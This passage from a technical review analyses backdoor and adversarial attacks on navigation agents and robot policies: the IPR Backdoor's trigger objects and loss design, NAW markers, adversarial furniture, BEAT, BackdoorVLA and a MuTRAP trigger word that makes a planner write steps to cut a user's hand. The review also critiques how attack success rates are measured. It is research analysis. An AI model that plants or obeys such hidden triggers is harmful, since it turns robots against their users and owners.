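The IPR Backdoor stops the agent where the object is, but only if an instruction happens to take it there. The attacker cannot choose the agent's route, whereas NAW can draw an agent through a particular door. A stop is also easy to notice, since the robot is standing in the wrong room. However, the attack is simpler to learn because the planted action is always "stop". The agent only has to detect that the object is somewhere around it, without working out which view to walk towards.

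In the corridor from the earlier example, viewpoints A to E are two metres apart and the goal is at E. If the painting is visible only from C, the agent stops four metres short of the goal and the route fails. If it is visible only from D, the agent stops two metres short and the route counts as a success, even though the backdoor has worked in both cases.

He and colleagues also propose a defensive use, which they did not test separately. A homeowner could have the agent stop before it enters a bedroom or a room with valuables, whatever anyone tells it to do. The rule needs no map and would work in any house where the owner can hang the right picture. But anyone could remove the protection by covering the picture, or block a corridor by hanging a copy there. The agent must also see the picture before it enters the room. Where a map exists, a list of forbidden places in the software that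 drives the robot would be easier to check and harder to fool.

The test-time attack in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* can produce the same behaviour without any poisoning. An object optimised to make R2R agents stop did so in up to 98.3% of the cases used to design it and 80.7% of validation cases. This paper describes the possible "no-go zones" as a harm. With the backdoor, however, an attacker can use an ordinary object with no suspicious pattern on its surface.

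### Why changing the labels was not enough

He and colleagues tested the parts of their attack by adding them one at a time, using the yoga ball as the trigger on HAMT. This 2021 navigation agent keeps an encoded record of its earlier steps and is built on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

| Training | SR | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean imitation learning | 56.1% | – |
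| See2Stop loss | 57.3% | 75% |
| See2Stop and Anchor losses | 40.1% | 2% |
| See2Stop, Anchor and Consistency losses | 56.0% | 100% |
| All three losses, plus reinforcement learning with the normal reward | 66.5% | 73% |
| All three losses, plus reinforcement learning with the altered reward | 66.2% | 100% |

The See2Stop loss is the direct approach. It replaces the teacher action with "stop" whenever the object is in view:

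$$L_{s2s} = \begin{cases} -\log p_t(\text{stop}) & \text{if the trigger is visible,}\\ -\log p_t(a^*_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This method applies the ordinary imitation loss to altered data, which make up 20% of each training batch. Someone who could only edit the dataset could do the same. The attack worked in 75% of trials and did not harm clean navigation.

The remaining failures probably come from the image encoder, the network that converts each view into a list of numbers called features. The parts of the agent that choose a move receive only these features, so if a ball in the corner of a room barely changes them, the agent has little to react to. A plot of the original encoder's features supports this explanation, because views with the ball are mixed in with views without it. The noise in NAW covers a whole view and probably changes the features more.

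### An encoder that recognises the trigger

The attacker therefore retrains the encoder before the agent learns to navigate. The Anchor loss pulls the features of triggered views towards the features of the written word "Stop":

$$L_{anc} = 1 - \cos(f_{poi},\, f_{anc}).$$

Here $f_{poi}$ is the feature vector of a view with the object pasted in, and $f_{anc}$ is the feature vector a text encoder produces for the word. The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction and equals 1 when their directions are identical. If the cosine for a view rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

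Used alone, this loss lowered the attack success rate to 2% and the agent's success rate on clean routes to 40%. The encoder can easily reduce the loss without learning to recognize the ball, by giving every image nearly the same features as the word "Stop". He and colleagues found that this had happened, with the features of clean and triggered views clustered together around those of the word.

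The agent whose every view resembles "Stop" still almost never stopped at the ball. This is likely because the rest of the agent learns what the features mean from the labels in the next stage of training. When triggered and clean views have almost the same features, it can't distinguish the views with the altered label from the others. Most views are clean, and the correct action at most viewpoints is to move, so it learns to keep moving.

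The Consistency loss closes off the easy solution. It compares the retrained encoder's features for a clean view, $f^{bd}_{cle}$, with those of the original encoder, $f^{og}_{cle}$:

$$L_{con} = 1 - \cos(f^{og}_{cle},\, f^{bd}_{cle}).$$

Together the two losses leave the encoder only one way to do well, which is to detect the object.

| What the encoder does | Anchor loss | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
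| Leaves all features as they were | High | Zero |
| Moves all views close to "Stop" | Near zero | High |
| Moves only views with the object close to "Stop" | Near zero | Near zero |

With both losses in place, the attack worked in every trial and clean navigation returned to 56%.

He and colleagues attribute the backdoor's success to a match in meaning between the object's features and those of the word for the planted behaviour. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that triggered views need features clearly different from those of clean views. They did not test an unrelated word, such as "Banana", or a random list of numbers as the anchor. If the rest of the agent learns from the labels what the features stand for, an arbitrary anchor might work just as well. A defender who searches for images whose features lie suspiciously close to "Stop" would find this backdoor but could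 miss a version with a different anchor.

### A reward that no longer contradicts the labels

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's success rate on clean routes by about ten percentage points, so a publisher who wants the agent to be downloaded has good reason to use it. With the normal reward, though, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 73%. He et al. attribute this drop to the same conflict between normal rewards and poisoned labels that NAW has to avoid. Under the normal reward, stopping in front of the yoga ball counts as a failure if the agent is still some distance from the goal.

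Their Backdoor-aware reward changes only the steps where the object is visible:

$$R_{ba} = \begin{cases} +r_1 & \text{if the trigger is visible and the agent stops,}\\ -r_2 & \text{if the trigger is visible and the agent moves on,}\\ R_{nav} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are positive numbers and $R_{nav}$ is the normal navigation reward. The attack success rate returned to 100%, and clean navigation stayed within half a percentage point of the agent trained with the normal reward. Unlike NAW, the IPR Backdoor keeps the full navigation reward, including the part for stopping at the goal, wherever the trigger is absent.

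The 73% figure matters for people who download an agent and train it further. Training with ordinary rewards seems to weaken this backdoor even if nobody is looking for it, but what remains would still be a serious problem. The experiment doesn't show how much more the backdoor would weaken with longer training.

No run combined the See2Stop loss and reinforcement learning with an unaltered encoder. That would have been the most informative test of an attacker who can edit only the dataset. The 75% from See2Stop alone was measured before reinforcement learning, and the normal reward would probably reduce it.

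### Three objects, two agents and smaller doses

He and colleagues repeated the full attack with all three objects and with a second agent, RecBert, also from 2021. The attack success rate was 100% in every combination. These tests used 52 to 117 instructions per object, and a program moved the agent along the recorded route to make sure it encountered the trigger. The table gives success rates on clean routes.

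| Agent and training | No backdoor | Yoga ball | Painting | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMT, imitation only | 55.5% | 56.1% | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| HAMT, with reinforcement | 65.9% | 66.2% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| RecBert, imitation only | 54.1% | 54.2% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| RecBert, with reinforcement | 60.6% | 61.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |

No backdoored agent differs from its clean counterpart by much more than one percentage point, and some score higher while others score lower. The clean HAMT agent is listed at 56.1% in the step-by-step experiment but 55.5% in the main results. This is probably a copying error, because 56.1% and the other navigation scores listed for the clean agent in the step-by-step experiment match those of the agent with the yoga-ball backdoor in the main results. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

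The researchers also tried two artificial patterns from earlier work on image classifiers, a black-and-white patch and a signal pattern called sig. Like the noise in NAW, these require access to the agent's images while it is running. Both worked in every trial but affected HAMT's normal behaviour slightly more. With sig, the agent trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 63.8% of clean routes, about two points below the clean agent. With the patch, it succeeded on 65.0% but walked 13.3 metres on average instead of 11.6. He and colleagues give no error ranges, and single training runs can differ by this much by chance.

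The attack still worked when the poisoning rate, here the share of altered examples in each training batch, was much lower than 20%. At 5%, the yoga ball stopped the agent in all trials after imitation learning alone and in 94% when reinforcement learning followed, a stage that had already weakened the attack once. At 10% and above, it stopped the agent every time. Clean success rates barely changed. The attacker in this study also retrains the encoder and sets the rewards, so these rates don't measure how little data an outsider would have to corrupt.

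### A navigation error that does not fit

The navigation error reported for HAMT with reinforcement learning and the yoga-ball backdoor is hard to believe. Navigation error is the average distance between where the agent stops and its goal. It is 5.85 metres with the yoga ball, compared with 3.70 without a backdoor, 3.81 with the painting and 3.79 with the door. Yet the yoga-ball agent succeeds at least as often as the others, and its routes are slightly shorter on average than the clean agent's.

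One might suspect that the planted behaviour was making the agent stop too early on clean routes. The arithmetic makes that unlikely. Suppose that every failed route ended where it began, about ten metres from the goal, and that every successful one ended at the very limit of three metres. With a success rate of 66%, the average error would be

$$0.66 \times 3 + 0.34 \times 10 \approx 5.4 \text{ metres},$$

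which is still below 5.85. The agent would have to walk well away from the goal on many of its failed routes while covering no more ground than the clean agent. A misprint for 3.85 would fit the other figures. But the same value appears in both sets of results, and He and colleagues don't comment on it. If it is correct, the backdoor changed the agent's clean behaviour in a way that the success rate doesn't register.

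### Changed pictures and contrary instructions

He and colleagues also changed the hue, brightness, contrast and saturation of the images, for both the yoga ball and the black-and-white patch. The attack still worked every time, and clean success stayed above 60%. The settings they illustrate all brighten the image, by up to 50%, so the attack remains untested in dimly lit rooms. They also pasted the yoga ball at random points along 99 routes in unseen buildings. It stopped the agent in 97% of trials, so the response evidently doesn't depend on the room where the real ball stood.

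The tests with changed instructions bear more directly on whether the backdoor overrides language. In one version, the instruction names only the destination. In another, it tells the agent to ignore the trigger, with wording such as "Keep moving when you see the exercise ball". The agent stopped in every trial. This suggests that the trigger makes the words irrelevant, but the evidence is limited because He and colleagues don't report whether a clean agent understands such a sentence. R2R instructions mostly describe where to go, so the agent may have had little practice with commands about what to disregard.

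A third version used 165 English instructions in the longer style of RxR, most of them written by ChatGPT, and again the agent always stopped. But this agent was trained on R2R, and agents trained on RxR may respond differently. In the *Hijacking* experiments, the object that made R2R agents stop had a much smaller effect on RxR agents. Most R2R routes are over by the point where the attack required a stop, after four to six steps on average, but RxR routes tend to be longer. Stopping that early therefore went against a strong tendency the RxR agents had learned in training. Poisoned labels might overcome that tendency where a test-time object could not, but nobody has shown this for the IPR Backdoor.

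### Objects that do more than halt a robot

He et al. say the main limitation of their work is that the backdoor only makes the agent stop, and they plan to study more complex actions. No later study appears to have done this with a poisoned agent on R2R or RxR. In principle, an attacker could combine the object pictures of the IPR Backdoor with the labels of NAW and train an agent to walk towards a painting. The Anchor loss would not apply directly, because the correct move would depend on where the painting is, and no single word describes that move. The agent would need features that show both whether the object is present and which direction it is in.

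Object triggers have set off longer behaviour in other kinds of robot. In the household agents of *BEAT*, a knife triggers a malicious plan that takes about nine steps on average, with success rates of up to 80%. When *BEAT* trained the agent on a simple mix of normal and malicious demonstrations, the agent started the malicious plan in up to 80% of cases where no trigger was present, a problem much like the one behind the Consistency loss. *BEAT* then added pairs of examples with identical histories, one with the object in view and one without, and trained the agent to prefer the malicious action when the object was visible and the normal action when it was not. Both studies had to train the agent explicitly on the trigger's absence as well as its presence, but He and colleagues separate the two cases in the encoder's features, while *BEAT* separates them in the choice of action.

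Most other examples involve robot arms. Li and colleagues list several under the heading of robot control, including TrojanRobot and GoBA. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting such backdoors, demonstrates GoBA on a real arm told to put a carrot in a pot. When an eggplant is on the table, the arm pursues the attacker's goal instead. An ordinary object can therefore redirect a physical robot, but this arm works on a small table and doesn't have to find its way through a building.

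The closest case in navigation uses an object that the robot feels instead of sees. *StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) poisons the planner of a simulated four-legged robot so that walking over a patch of small stones or low spikes makes it head for a cylinder that stands in for a person. The planner chose the malicious target in 76.25% of recorded cases with the real trigger and behaved normally in 98.75% of clean ones. Bumping into a wall or stumbling can produce similar signals in the feet, so the researchers included such events in training as cases where the robot should behave normally. In the test, the planner ignored 92.5% of them. The backdoor selects a destination, but the robot explores a single room and does not follow a route described in words.

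## From one hijacked step to a whole route

An attacker who wants an agent to end up in a particular room usually needs it to make several wrong decisions in a row. In the corridor from the earlier example, which runs from viewpoint A to E, room Y opens off C and room Z lies beyond Y. Suppose the instruction leads to E and the attacker wants the agent in Z. The agent will reach C by following the instruction, but there it has to turn into Y instead of continuing to D. At Y it has to go on to Z, although the instruction mentions neither room. At Z it has to stop, or it may walk back to the corridor and continue to E.

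Neither NAW nor the IPR Backdoor reports route completion, the share of trials in which the agent travels the attacker's whole route. Their attack success rates measure single steps. NAW also has no marker that means "stop here". An attacker could in principle train one agent to respond to both noise that marks the doors and an object that marks the end, but neither study tried this.

### Steering every step or setting the destination

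*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes action-level backdoors, which make the agent take a specific action whenever the trigger is present, from policy-level backdoors, which change the agent's long-term objective without dictating the actions that lead to it. In the paper's driving examples, a policy-level trigger could change a car's destination from a school to a hospital, whatever the route. With an action-level backdoor, the attacker would have to activate the trigger several times to make the car miss its exit, turn into a side street and finally stop somewhere secluded.

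By these definitions, NAW and the IPR Backdoor are both action-level. With a chain of NAW's markers, the attacker sets the route inside the building and can change it after training by moving the markers. A policy-level backdoor needs only one trigger, but the attacker has to choose the destination before training. This is a serious restriction in buildings the agent has never entered, because it can't have learned a turn-by-turn route through them. It could still have learned a rule that makes sense anywhere, such as "go to the nearest bathroom", but it would have to find the room with its ordinary navigation skills.

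Dai and colleagues also tested what happens when an action-level trigger stays on, using models that learn from recorded behaviour to control simulated robots. Without the trigger, the backdoored model earned 87% of the clean model's reward. This fell to 77% when the trigger lasted five steps and to 2% when it lasted ten. Dai and colleagues conclude that an action-level backdoor can hijack the whole course of an agent's behaviour. But a low reward shows only that the agent failed at its own task. A walking robot would also earn very little if it fell over without going where the attacker wanted.

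### What a chain of markers would achieve

The published rates for NAW allow a rough estimate of route completion. Suppose that a route needs $k$ markers, that the agent follows each one with probability $q$ whatever happened before, and that a single miss takes it off the route for good. Then

$$\text{route completion} = q^k .$$

R2R paths have about five moves on average and RxR paths about eight. The table applies the formula to NAW's attack success rates in unseen buildings.

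| Dataset and agent | ASR for one marker | Three markers | Five markers | Eight markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, CLIP-ViL | 0.85 | 61% | 44% | 27% |
| R2R, EnvDrop | 0.68 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| RxR, CLIP-ViL | 0.73 | 39% | 21% | 8% |
| RxR, EnvDrop | 0.66 | 29% | 13% | 4% |

Most routes can therefore fail even when the rate for one step looks high. The agent would have to follow each marker with a probability of 0.87 to complete half of all five-marker routes, and 0.98 to complete 90% of them. Small differences between attacks also grow along the route. Zhang and colleagues compared NAW with Badnets, an older attack on image classifiers, which they adapted by changing only the images and the target viewpoints. In unseen R2R buildings, CLIP-ViL followed the Badnets marker at 92% of marked steps, seven percentage points more than with NAW. Over five markers, that difference would raise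 route completion from 44% to 66%.

A route that fails partway may still serve the attacker. With five markers, an agent that follows each one with probability 0.85 follows 3.2 on average before its first miss, and an agent with probability 0.68 follows 1.8. By then the agent may already be in a room where its owner doesn't want it. Many useful attacks would also need fewer markers. If the bedroom door is beside the instructed route, for example, one marker gets the agent inside.

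### Why the estimate could be too low or too high

The formula assumes that missing one marker doesn't change the chance of missing the next. Without that assumption, the share of routes completed can vary widely. Suppose each of five markers works in 85% of trials. If all the misses fall in the same trials, the agent completes 85% of routes. If every miss falls in a different trial, 75% of trials contain a miss and the agent completes only 25% of routes. If each marker works in 68% of trials, the agent could complete anywhere from 0 to 68% of routes.

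Misses probably do cluster to some extent, because the marker may be easier to recognise in some buildings than in others. Suppose the agent follows every marker on half of the routes and 70% of markers on the other half. The average is still 0.85, but route completion is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1^5 + 0.7^5\right) = 0.58,$$

well above 44%. Variation between routes always pushes the result in this direction. The instruction may also lose influence once the agent has left the path it describes, because its words no longer match what the agent sees. That would make later markers easier to follow than the first.

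Other effects work against the attacker. NAW adds noise at 30% of training steps, so only about one in 400 stretches of five steps has this marker at every step. At the 10% rate used in the tests, the figure is one in 100,000. The published rates therefore mostly measure the response to an isolated marker after several ordinary moves. An agent that has just obeyed three markers may respond differently, because its history of views conflicts with its instruction. Agents that practise on their own mistakes also learn to return to the right path, so they might turn around at the first step without a marker. A detour makes the route longer, and the agent may stop after its usual number of moves.

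Markers that stay in place would create another problem, because an agent walking along a row of printed patterns would often see two or three at once, including the one it has just passed. NAW never marks more than one view at a time, so nothing in the agent's training determines which pattern it should follow. An attacker who can edit the camera images while the robot is moving avoids this problem, and could also respond to a miss by marking the way back. The miss would then only cause a delay, unless the agent had stopped.

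Zhang and colleagues drew a complete hijacked route, in which a row of red flags leads the agent away from the kitchen named in the instruction and into a bedroom. They write that an attacker can insert triggers to "depict a new path", but their experiments did not test such a path from end to end.

### A painted sofa that redirects the agent

*Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* reports the closest measured result on R2R and RxR. The attack happens at test time and does not involve poisoning. In these experiments, the optimised object was a piece of furniture intended to send the published HAMT agent along a different route.

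They began with a three-dimensional model of a building from the datasets. For each case, they picked a viewpoint on an instructed route where a chair, cabinet, table, plant, sofa or television filled at least 40% of one view. They then picked a destination at least three metres from the true goal. If $\hat v_0, \hat v_1, \dots$ are the moves along the shortest path to that destination, with "stop" as the last one, the loss is

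$$\ell = -\sum_t \log \pi\left(\hat v_t \mid \text{instruction, route so far, views so far}\right).$$

This loss has the same form as the one in imitation learning, but here a program adjusts the colours on the surface of the furniture instead of the agent's weights. Each colour can change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program optimises the colours over several instructions and several ways of approaching the object so that they also work on other routes. Optimising one object took about 40 minutes on R2R and 90 minutes on RxR.

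In the tests, a program moved HAMT along the instructed route as far as the object and then let it navigate freely. The instructions and routes were new to the agent, but it had learned to navigate in the same buildings. The tests covered 273 cases on R2R and 254 on RxR. All the scores below compare the agent's behaviour with the attacker's route, and the unaltered columns show how often it went there anyway.

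| | R2R, unaltered | R2R, altered | RxR, unaltered | RxR, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops within three metres of the attacker's destination | 3.7% | 21.6% | 5.5% | 20.5% |
| Reaches the destination at any point | 11.4% | 38.5% | 35.4% | 78.7% |
| nDTW against the attacker's route (out of 100) | 30.6 | 46.7 | 14.4 | 21.3 |

The agents stopped at the attacker's destination in about one case in five. This figure measures only arrival, since an agent that got there by another path would also count. nDTW rose, so the agents did move closer to the intended path, but an average of 46.7 is far from a match.

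On RxR, HAMT reached the attacker's destination in 79% of cases but stopped there in only 20%. The researchers again attribute this to a tendency not to stop early, because the routes there were two to three steps shorter than those in HAMT's training data. If the attacker only wants the robot's camera in a certain room, passing through may be enough. But the 79% overstates the object's influence, because HAMT passed the same spot in 35% of cases when the furniture looked normal.

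In the same study, objects that only had to make the agent stop worked in 76.0% of R2R test cases, while those that had to steer it along longer routes worked in 21.6%. The comparison is rough because the two tests didn't use exactly the same cases, but the agent, dataset and method were the same. It suggests that an attack can succeed far less often when it has to control several decisions instead of one. On RxR, where making the agent stop early was already difficult, the figures were 25.2% and 20.5%.

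The altered objects made HAMT miss its true goal more often than they led it to the attacker's destination. Its success rate fell by 29 percentage points on R2R and 33 on RxR, while its arrivals at the attacker's destination rose by only 18 and 15 points. Many of the runs that missed the goal therefore ended somewhere that neither the user nor the attacker had chosen.

The object had to keep influencing the agent after the first turn. In a smaller comparison, 4.1% of agents reached the attacker's destination when the program optimised the object's appearance only from the viewpoint where the attack began, and 19.1% did when it also included the next two viewpoints. Objects that filled more of the agent's view along the attacker's route worked better, and sofas worked especially well. Mentioning the object in the instruction made no measurable difference.

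An attacker using this method would need HAMT's weights, a model of the building, and a new object for every route. A backdoor would remove the need to design each object. It is not known whether a backdoor would also raise the arrival rate, because nobody has reported that rate for a poisoned agent on these datasets.

### Backdoors that continue after the first sight of a trigger

The household agents in *BEAT* are the clearest example of a policy-level backdoor. Let $\hat t$ be the first step at which the trigger object is visible. The attacker wants the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, to be

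$$\tilde\pi = \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{benign}} & \text{for } t < \hat t,\\ \pi^{\text{attack}} & \text{for } t \ge \hat t. \end{cases}$$

The agent should switch to the malicious plan when the object first appears and keep following it even if it turns away. At each step, though, the agent receives only the current image and a written record of its earlier actions and their results. If the object is out of sight, the agent can infer only from this record that it has already switched.

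In the training examples, an ordinary agent worked on a household task until the trigger came into view. A fixed program then took over and demonstrated the malicious plan, such as picking up a knife and putting it on the sofa. The attack counted as successful only if the agent finished the plan, which in this example meant that the knife was on the sofa at the end. The two open models that received the full training completed the plan in 59 to 81% of trials, depending on the model and the set of tasks. GPT-4o completed it in 32% and 56% of trials, but the researchers could train it only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without the contrastive stage.

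Learning when to start the malicious plan did not ensure that the agent could finish it. A version trained only on the contrastive pairs, which teach the agent when to switch, started the plan at almost exactly the right moments (0.99 out of 1 for precision and recall combined) but achieved the goal in only 58% of trials. Adding full demonstrations of normal and malicious behaviour lowered the score slightly, to 0.92, but raised the success rate to 78%. The remaining failures in this set of tasks often came from errors in moving, turning or grasping after the agent had switched.

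The same agents completed only 18 to 34% of their ordinary tasks. They did better on the attacker's task, probably because it was always the same while the ordinary tasks varied. A navigation backdoor with one fixed destination might have the same advantage.

*BEAT* is relevant to navigators built on large multimodal models because its agents are also built on them and respond to an object that looks different from every angle. The knife also activated the backdoor in 92.3% of trials when the researchers put it in unlikely places such as bathrooms and gardens. That figure measures only how often the backdoor activated, not how often the agent completed the malicious goal. The agent could also recognise that goal when it got there, since it could see both the knife and the sofa. A route through particular doors has no such landmark unless the attacker provides one.

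### Robot arms and the gap between disruption and control

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap in more detail for robot arms. It compares attacks on three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, in a collection of simulated tabletop tasks called LIBERO. An attack that only had to make the arm fail at its task succeeded in more than 98% of trials on average for every model. The paper's own attack, BackdoorVLA, which had to make the arm carry out a specific sequence of movements, succeeded in 58.4% of trials on average, and in only 28.1% on LIBERO-10, the set with the most varied tasks. On a real arm, it succeeded in 50% of trials on average.

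BackdoorVLA's trigger combines an object on the table with the word "magic" in the instruction, and the attacker poisons 4% of the demonstrations. The word alone led to the attacker's movements in 66.7% of trials, compared with 58.4% for the word and object together and 46.2% for the object alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the two parts of the trigger interfere with each other during training. A word could have a further advantage against a navigation agent, because it stays in the instruction for the whole route, while an object disappears from view when the agent turns a corner. The robot-arm studies can't test this because their cameras show the same small table throughout.

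Huang and colleagues' attack reached 86.4% in one set of tasks with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. They broke the behaviour into stages: approaching the trigger object, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it over a plate and leaving it standing there. With every attack they tested, the arm almost always approached the object. The share of trials still on course fell by 50 percentage points between lifting and releasing with GoBA, and by 45 points between releasing and stable placement with their version of BackdoorVLA. With their own attack, 90.2% of trials were still on course after the release.

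Measuring only the approach would have made all these attacks look about equally effective. NAW's attack success rate has a similar limitation. A navigation study could also count stages by reporting the share of agents still on the attacker's route after one, two and three moves.

The 86.4% success rate also depended on an optimised trigger object and a training procedure that Huang and colleagues designed to keep the many clean demonstrations from outweighing the few poisoned ones. With this procedure but an unmodified object, the rate was 20.4%. With the optimised object but ordinary training, it was 68.8%. The attacker therefore needs access to the model's weights and control over its training, so the result doesn't show what someone could achieve by adding a few poisoned routes to a public dataset. On a real robot arm, the attack prevented the original task in 72 of 80 trials and completed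 the attacker's task in 46. Huang and colleagues leave open whether their backdoor would work in new surroundings, where navigation agents are normally tested.

Results for BackdoorVLA differ sharply between the two papers. On the OpenVLA model, Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 61% with 2% of the demonstrations poisoned, while Huang and colleagues report 11% for their version with 1% poisoned. Halving the share of poisoned demonstrations is unlikely to explain such a drop, and the choice of target may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues took the malicious movements from the benchmark's own demonstrations, so the clean data could have helped to teach them. Huang and colleagues required the arm to pick up the trigger object itself. If this explanation is right, a backdoor that sends a navigation agent to a bedroom or kitchen would only need to teach it when to go there,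 because clean R2R routes already teach it to walk to those rooms.

### A malicious plan made in advance

A robot can also plan all its actions before it moves. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) attacks planners in which a language model turns a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. The attack does not alter the language model, which runs on a central server. Each robot adds a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that adapts the model to the robot's job. The attacker either poisons the soft prompt's training data or has access to its training. When a trigger word appears in the request, the soft prompt leads the model to write a malicious plan. In one case, the made-up word "herical" caused a kitchen robot's planner to include steps for cutting the user's hand in 100% of trials.

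The chain calculation doesn't apply to such a planner. No new camera image arrives between planned steps, so the robot can't use what it sees to correct the plan to match the original request. But the 100% refers to steps in the written plan, which a robot could still fail to carry out. Al Nahian and colleagues also demonstrated malicious behaviour on a physical robot in their laboratory.

In an unfamiliar building, a planner could not list viewpoints in advance, but it could replace the user's instruction with another, such as "go into the bedroom on the left and stop". A navigation agent with no backdoor would then follow it. HAMT reaches its goal on about 66% of R2R routes in unseen buildings, so if the planner always replaced the instruction with one as clear as those in R2R, the robot would go to the wrong room about 66% of the time. This is more than the 44% estimated for five of NAW's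 markers, and the attacker would not have to place anything in the building. However, the planner would have to know enough about the building to write a usable instruction, and no experiment has tested such a planner with an ordinary navigation agent.

The trigger word also has to appear in the instruction. Someone who types instructions to the robot could easily add "herical". If the instruction is spoken, the speech recogniser would have to transcribe the word with the same spelling, and it might well replace an unknown word with a familiar one.

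Al Nahian and colleagues trained up to 20 trigger words into one soft prompt, and each word can start a different plan. In navigation, this would partly offset the main weakness of policy-level backdoors, because the attacker could prepare one word for the bedroom, another for the front door and another for the cellar. The attacker would still have to include every destination in the training, whereas someone with a working set of markers could choose a new destination at the time of the attack.

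## What attack success rates measure

An attack success rate (ASR) is the number of times an attack worked divided by the number of opportunities it had to work. Studies of navigation agents and robots define both successes and opportunities differently, so their ASRs can measure quite different things.

### The events that different papers count

Zhang and colleagues calculate NAW's ASR per step, as the share of marked steps at which the agent chooses the marked view. Only about 10% of steps are marked, so a route with six decisions has 0.6 markers on average, and about half of such routes have none. Even with an ASR of 0.85, the attack could therefore have changed at most 47% of six-decision routes.

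He and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) of the IPR Backdoor as the share of trigger sightings at which the agent stops. In their test, a program leads the agent to the trigger object. An agent that moves freely may take a wrong turn before reaching it. If it reaches the object in 70% of runs and always stops there, the attack works in 100% of sightings but only 70% of runs. An attacker who leaves a yoga ball in a hallway as the trigger would have the 70% success rate.

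In PINA, the prompt-injection attack, Liu and colleagues count failed missions, using five times the standard deviation of SPL as the threshold. The indoor agent rarely did well even without an attack, so its scores had little room to drop. The simplest injection had an attack success rate of 25% on the GPT-3.5 version of this agent, although SPL fell by only three points out of 100 and the navigation error didn't change. They don't state how many missions they ran, but the indoor rates in their main comparison are all multiples of one sixteenth, allowing for rounding, which would fit a test of only 16 missions.

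The fourth quantity is route completion, and its closest equivalents come from studies of other kinds of robots. *BEAT* counts finished malicious plans. Huang and colleagues report how often a robot arm fails its original task and how often it completes the attacker's. In one set of tasks, the older attack GoBA made the arm fail in 94.2% of trials but complete the attacker's task in only 35.6%.

### Ten trials of one agent

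Suppose an agent has both backdoors. It follows noise markers and stops when it sees a certain painting. The instruction leads along a corridor to the kitchen. The attacker marks three successive doors, starting with one on the corridor, and hangs the painting in the bedroom behind the third. The agent moves freely in ten trials.

| Trials | What happens | Markers seen | Markers followed | Stops at painting | Failed missions | Attacker's route completed |
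|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Follows every marker and stops in the bedroom | 12 | 12 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Misses the third marker and gets lost | 3 | 2 | Never sees it | 1 | 0 |
| 6–7 | Misses the second marker and gets lost | 4 | 2 | Never sees it | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | Ignores the first marker and reaches the kitchen | 1 | 0 | Never sees it | 0 | 0 |
| 9–10 | Takes a wrong turn before the first marker and gets lost | 0 | 0 | Never sees it | 2 | 0 |
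| Total | | 20 | 16 | 4 of 4 | 9 | 4 |

The attack succeeds in 16 of 20 cases (80%) when success is counted by marked steps, as in NAW, and in 100% when it is counted by sightings of the painting, as in the IPR Backdoor. The mission fails in 90% of trials, whether or not the attack caused the failure, and the agent completes the attacker's route in 40%.

The 100% counts only the trials in which the agent had already walked to the bedroom and excludes the other six. The 90% includes two trials in which the agent got lost without seeing a trigger. A researcher could truthfully publish any of these four figures as the attack success rate.

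### What an unattacked agent does in the same test

An ASR should be compared with a control, which is the rate at which an unattacked agent does the same thing under the same conditions. On the longest of the simulated tasks that Huang and colleagues used, GoBA made the model OpenVLA fail in 96.2% of trials. A clean copy of OpenVLA failed in 56.0% with the same object on the table, so the attack accounts for about 40 percentage points of the failure rate. Across all their models and tasks, clean models failed in 3.8 to 56.0% of trials but never completed the attacker's task. A robot can fail for many reasons, but it is unlikely to put a particular object on a particular plate by accident. A control therefore matters much less when the ASR measures completion of the attacker's task.

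As a control, Zhang and colleagues report that unattacked agents chose the marked view at 5 to 12% of marked steps, which is surprisingly low. R2R viewpoints have about four neighbours, so if the program marked one of the open directions at random, an agent that ignored the noise would choose the marked view about a fifth of the time. Few of the markers can have been on views that lead nowhere, because attacked agents could not have followed those. Perhaps the program never marked the correct direction, in which case every followed marker was a real diversion. Or perhaps unattacked agents avoid noisy images, in which case up to about a quarter of the followed markers may have been on the direction the agent would have taken anyway. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they chose which view to mark.

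He and colleagues report no ASR for an unattacked agent. This matters because every agent is supposed to stop once per route, so an ordinary agent should also stop beside the yoga ball if the route ends there. Their experiment with an agent trained with the Anchor loss but without the Consistency loss partly fills the gap. That agent never learned to recognise the ball and stopped there in only 2% of trials, so few of the yoga-ball routes can end beside it. However, the agent also navigated much worse than a normal one, which makes it a poor substitute for a control, and no similar figure exists for the painting or the door.

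### Fifty-two instructions, but perhaps only four routes

The tests with real objects used 52 instruction-route pairs for the yoga ball, 117 for the painting and 104 for the door. People wrote only 12, 27 and 24 of these instructions, respectively. ChatGPT wrote the rest as paraphrases.

He and colleagues don't give the number of routes, but the 12 instructions probably cover four. R2R has three human-written instructions per route, so 12 instructions cover at least four routes. Four routes with three of these instructions and ten paraphrases each would give exactly 52 pairs. The same pattern gives 104 pairs for eight routes and 117 for nine.

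Trials that use thirteen wordings of one route are not independent, because the program moves the agent past the same ball at the same viewpoints each time and the agent receives the same images. If the backdoor works as intended, the wording doesn't affect the attack either, so changing the wording repeats nearly the same experiment.

The difference is large when an attack never fails. If an attack works with probability $q$ in each independent trial, it works in all $n$ trials with probability $q^n$. The lowest rate that would still produce such a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

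$$q = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Object | Pairs | Human-written | Likely routes | Lowest plausible rate if every pair is independent | Lowest plausible rate if only routes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoga ball | 52 | 12 | 4 | 94% | 47% |
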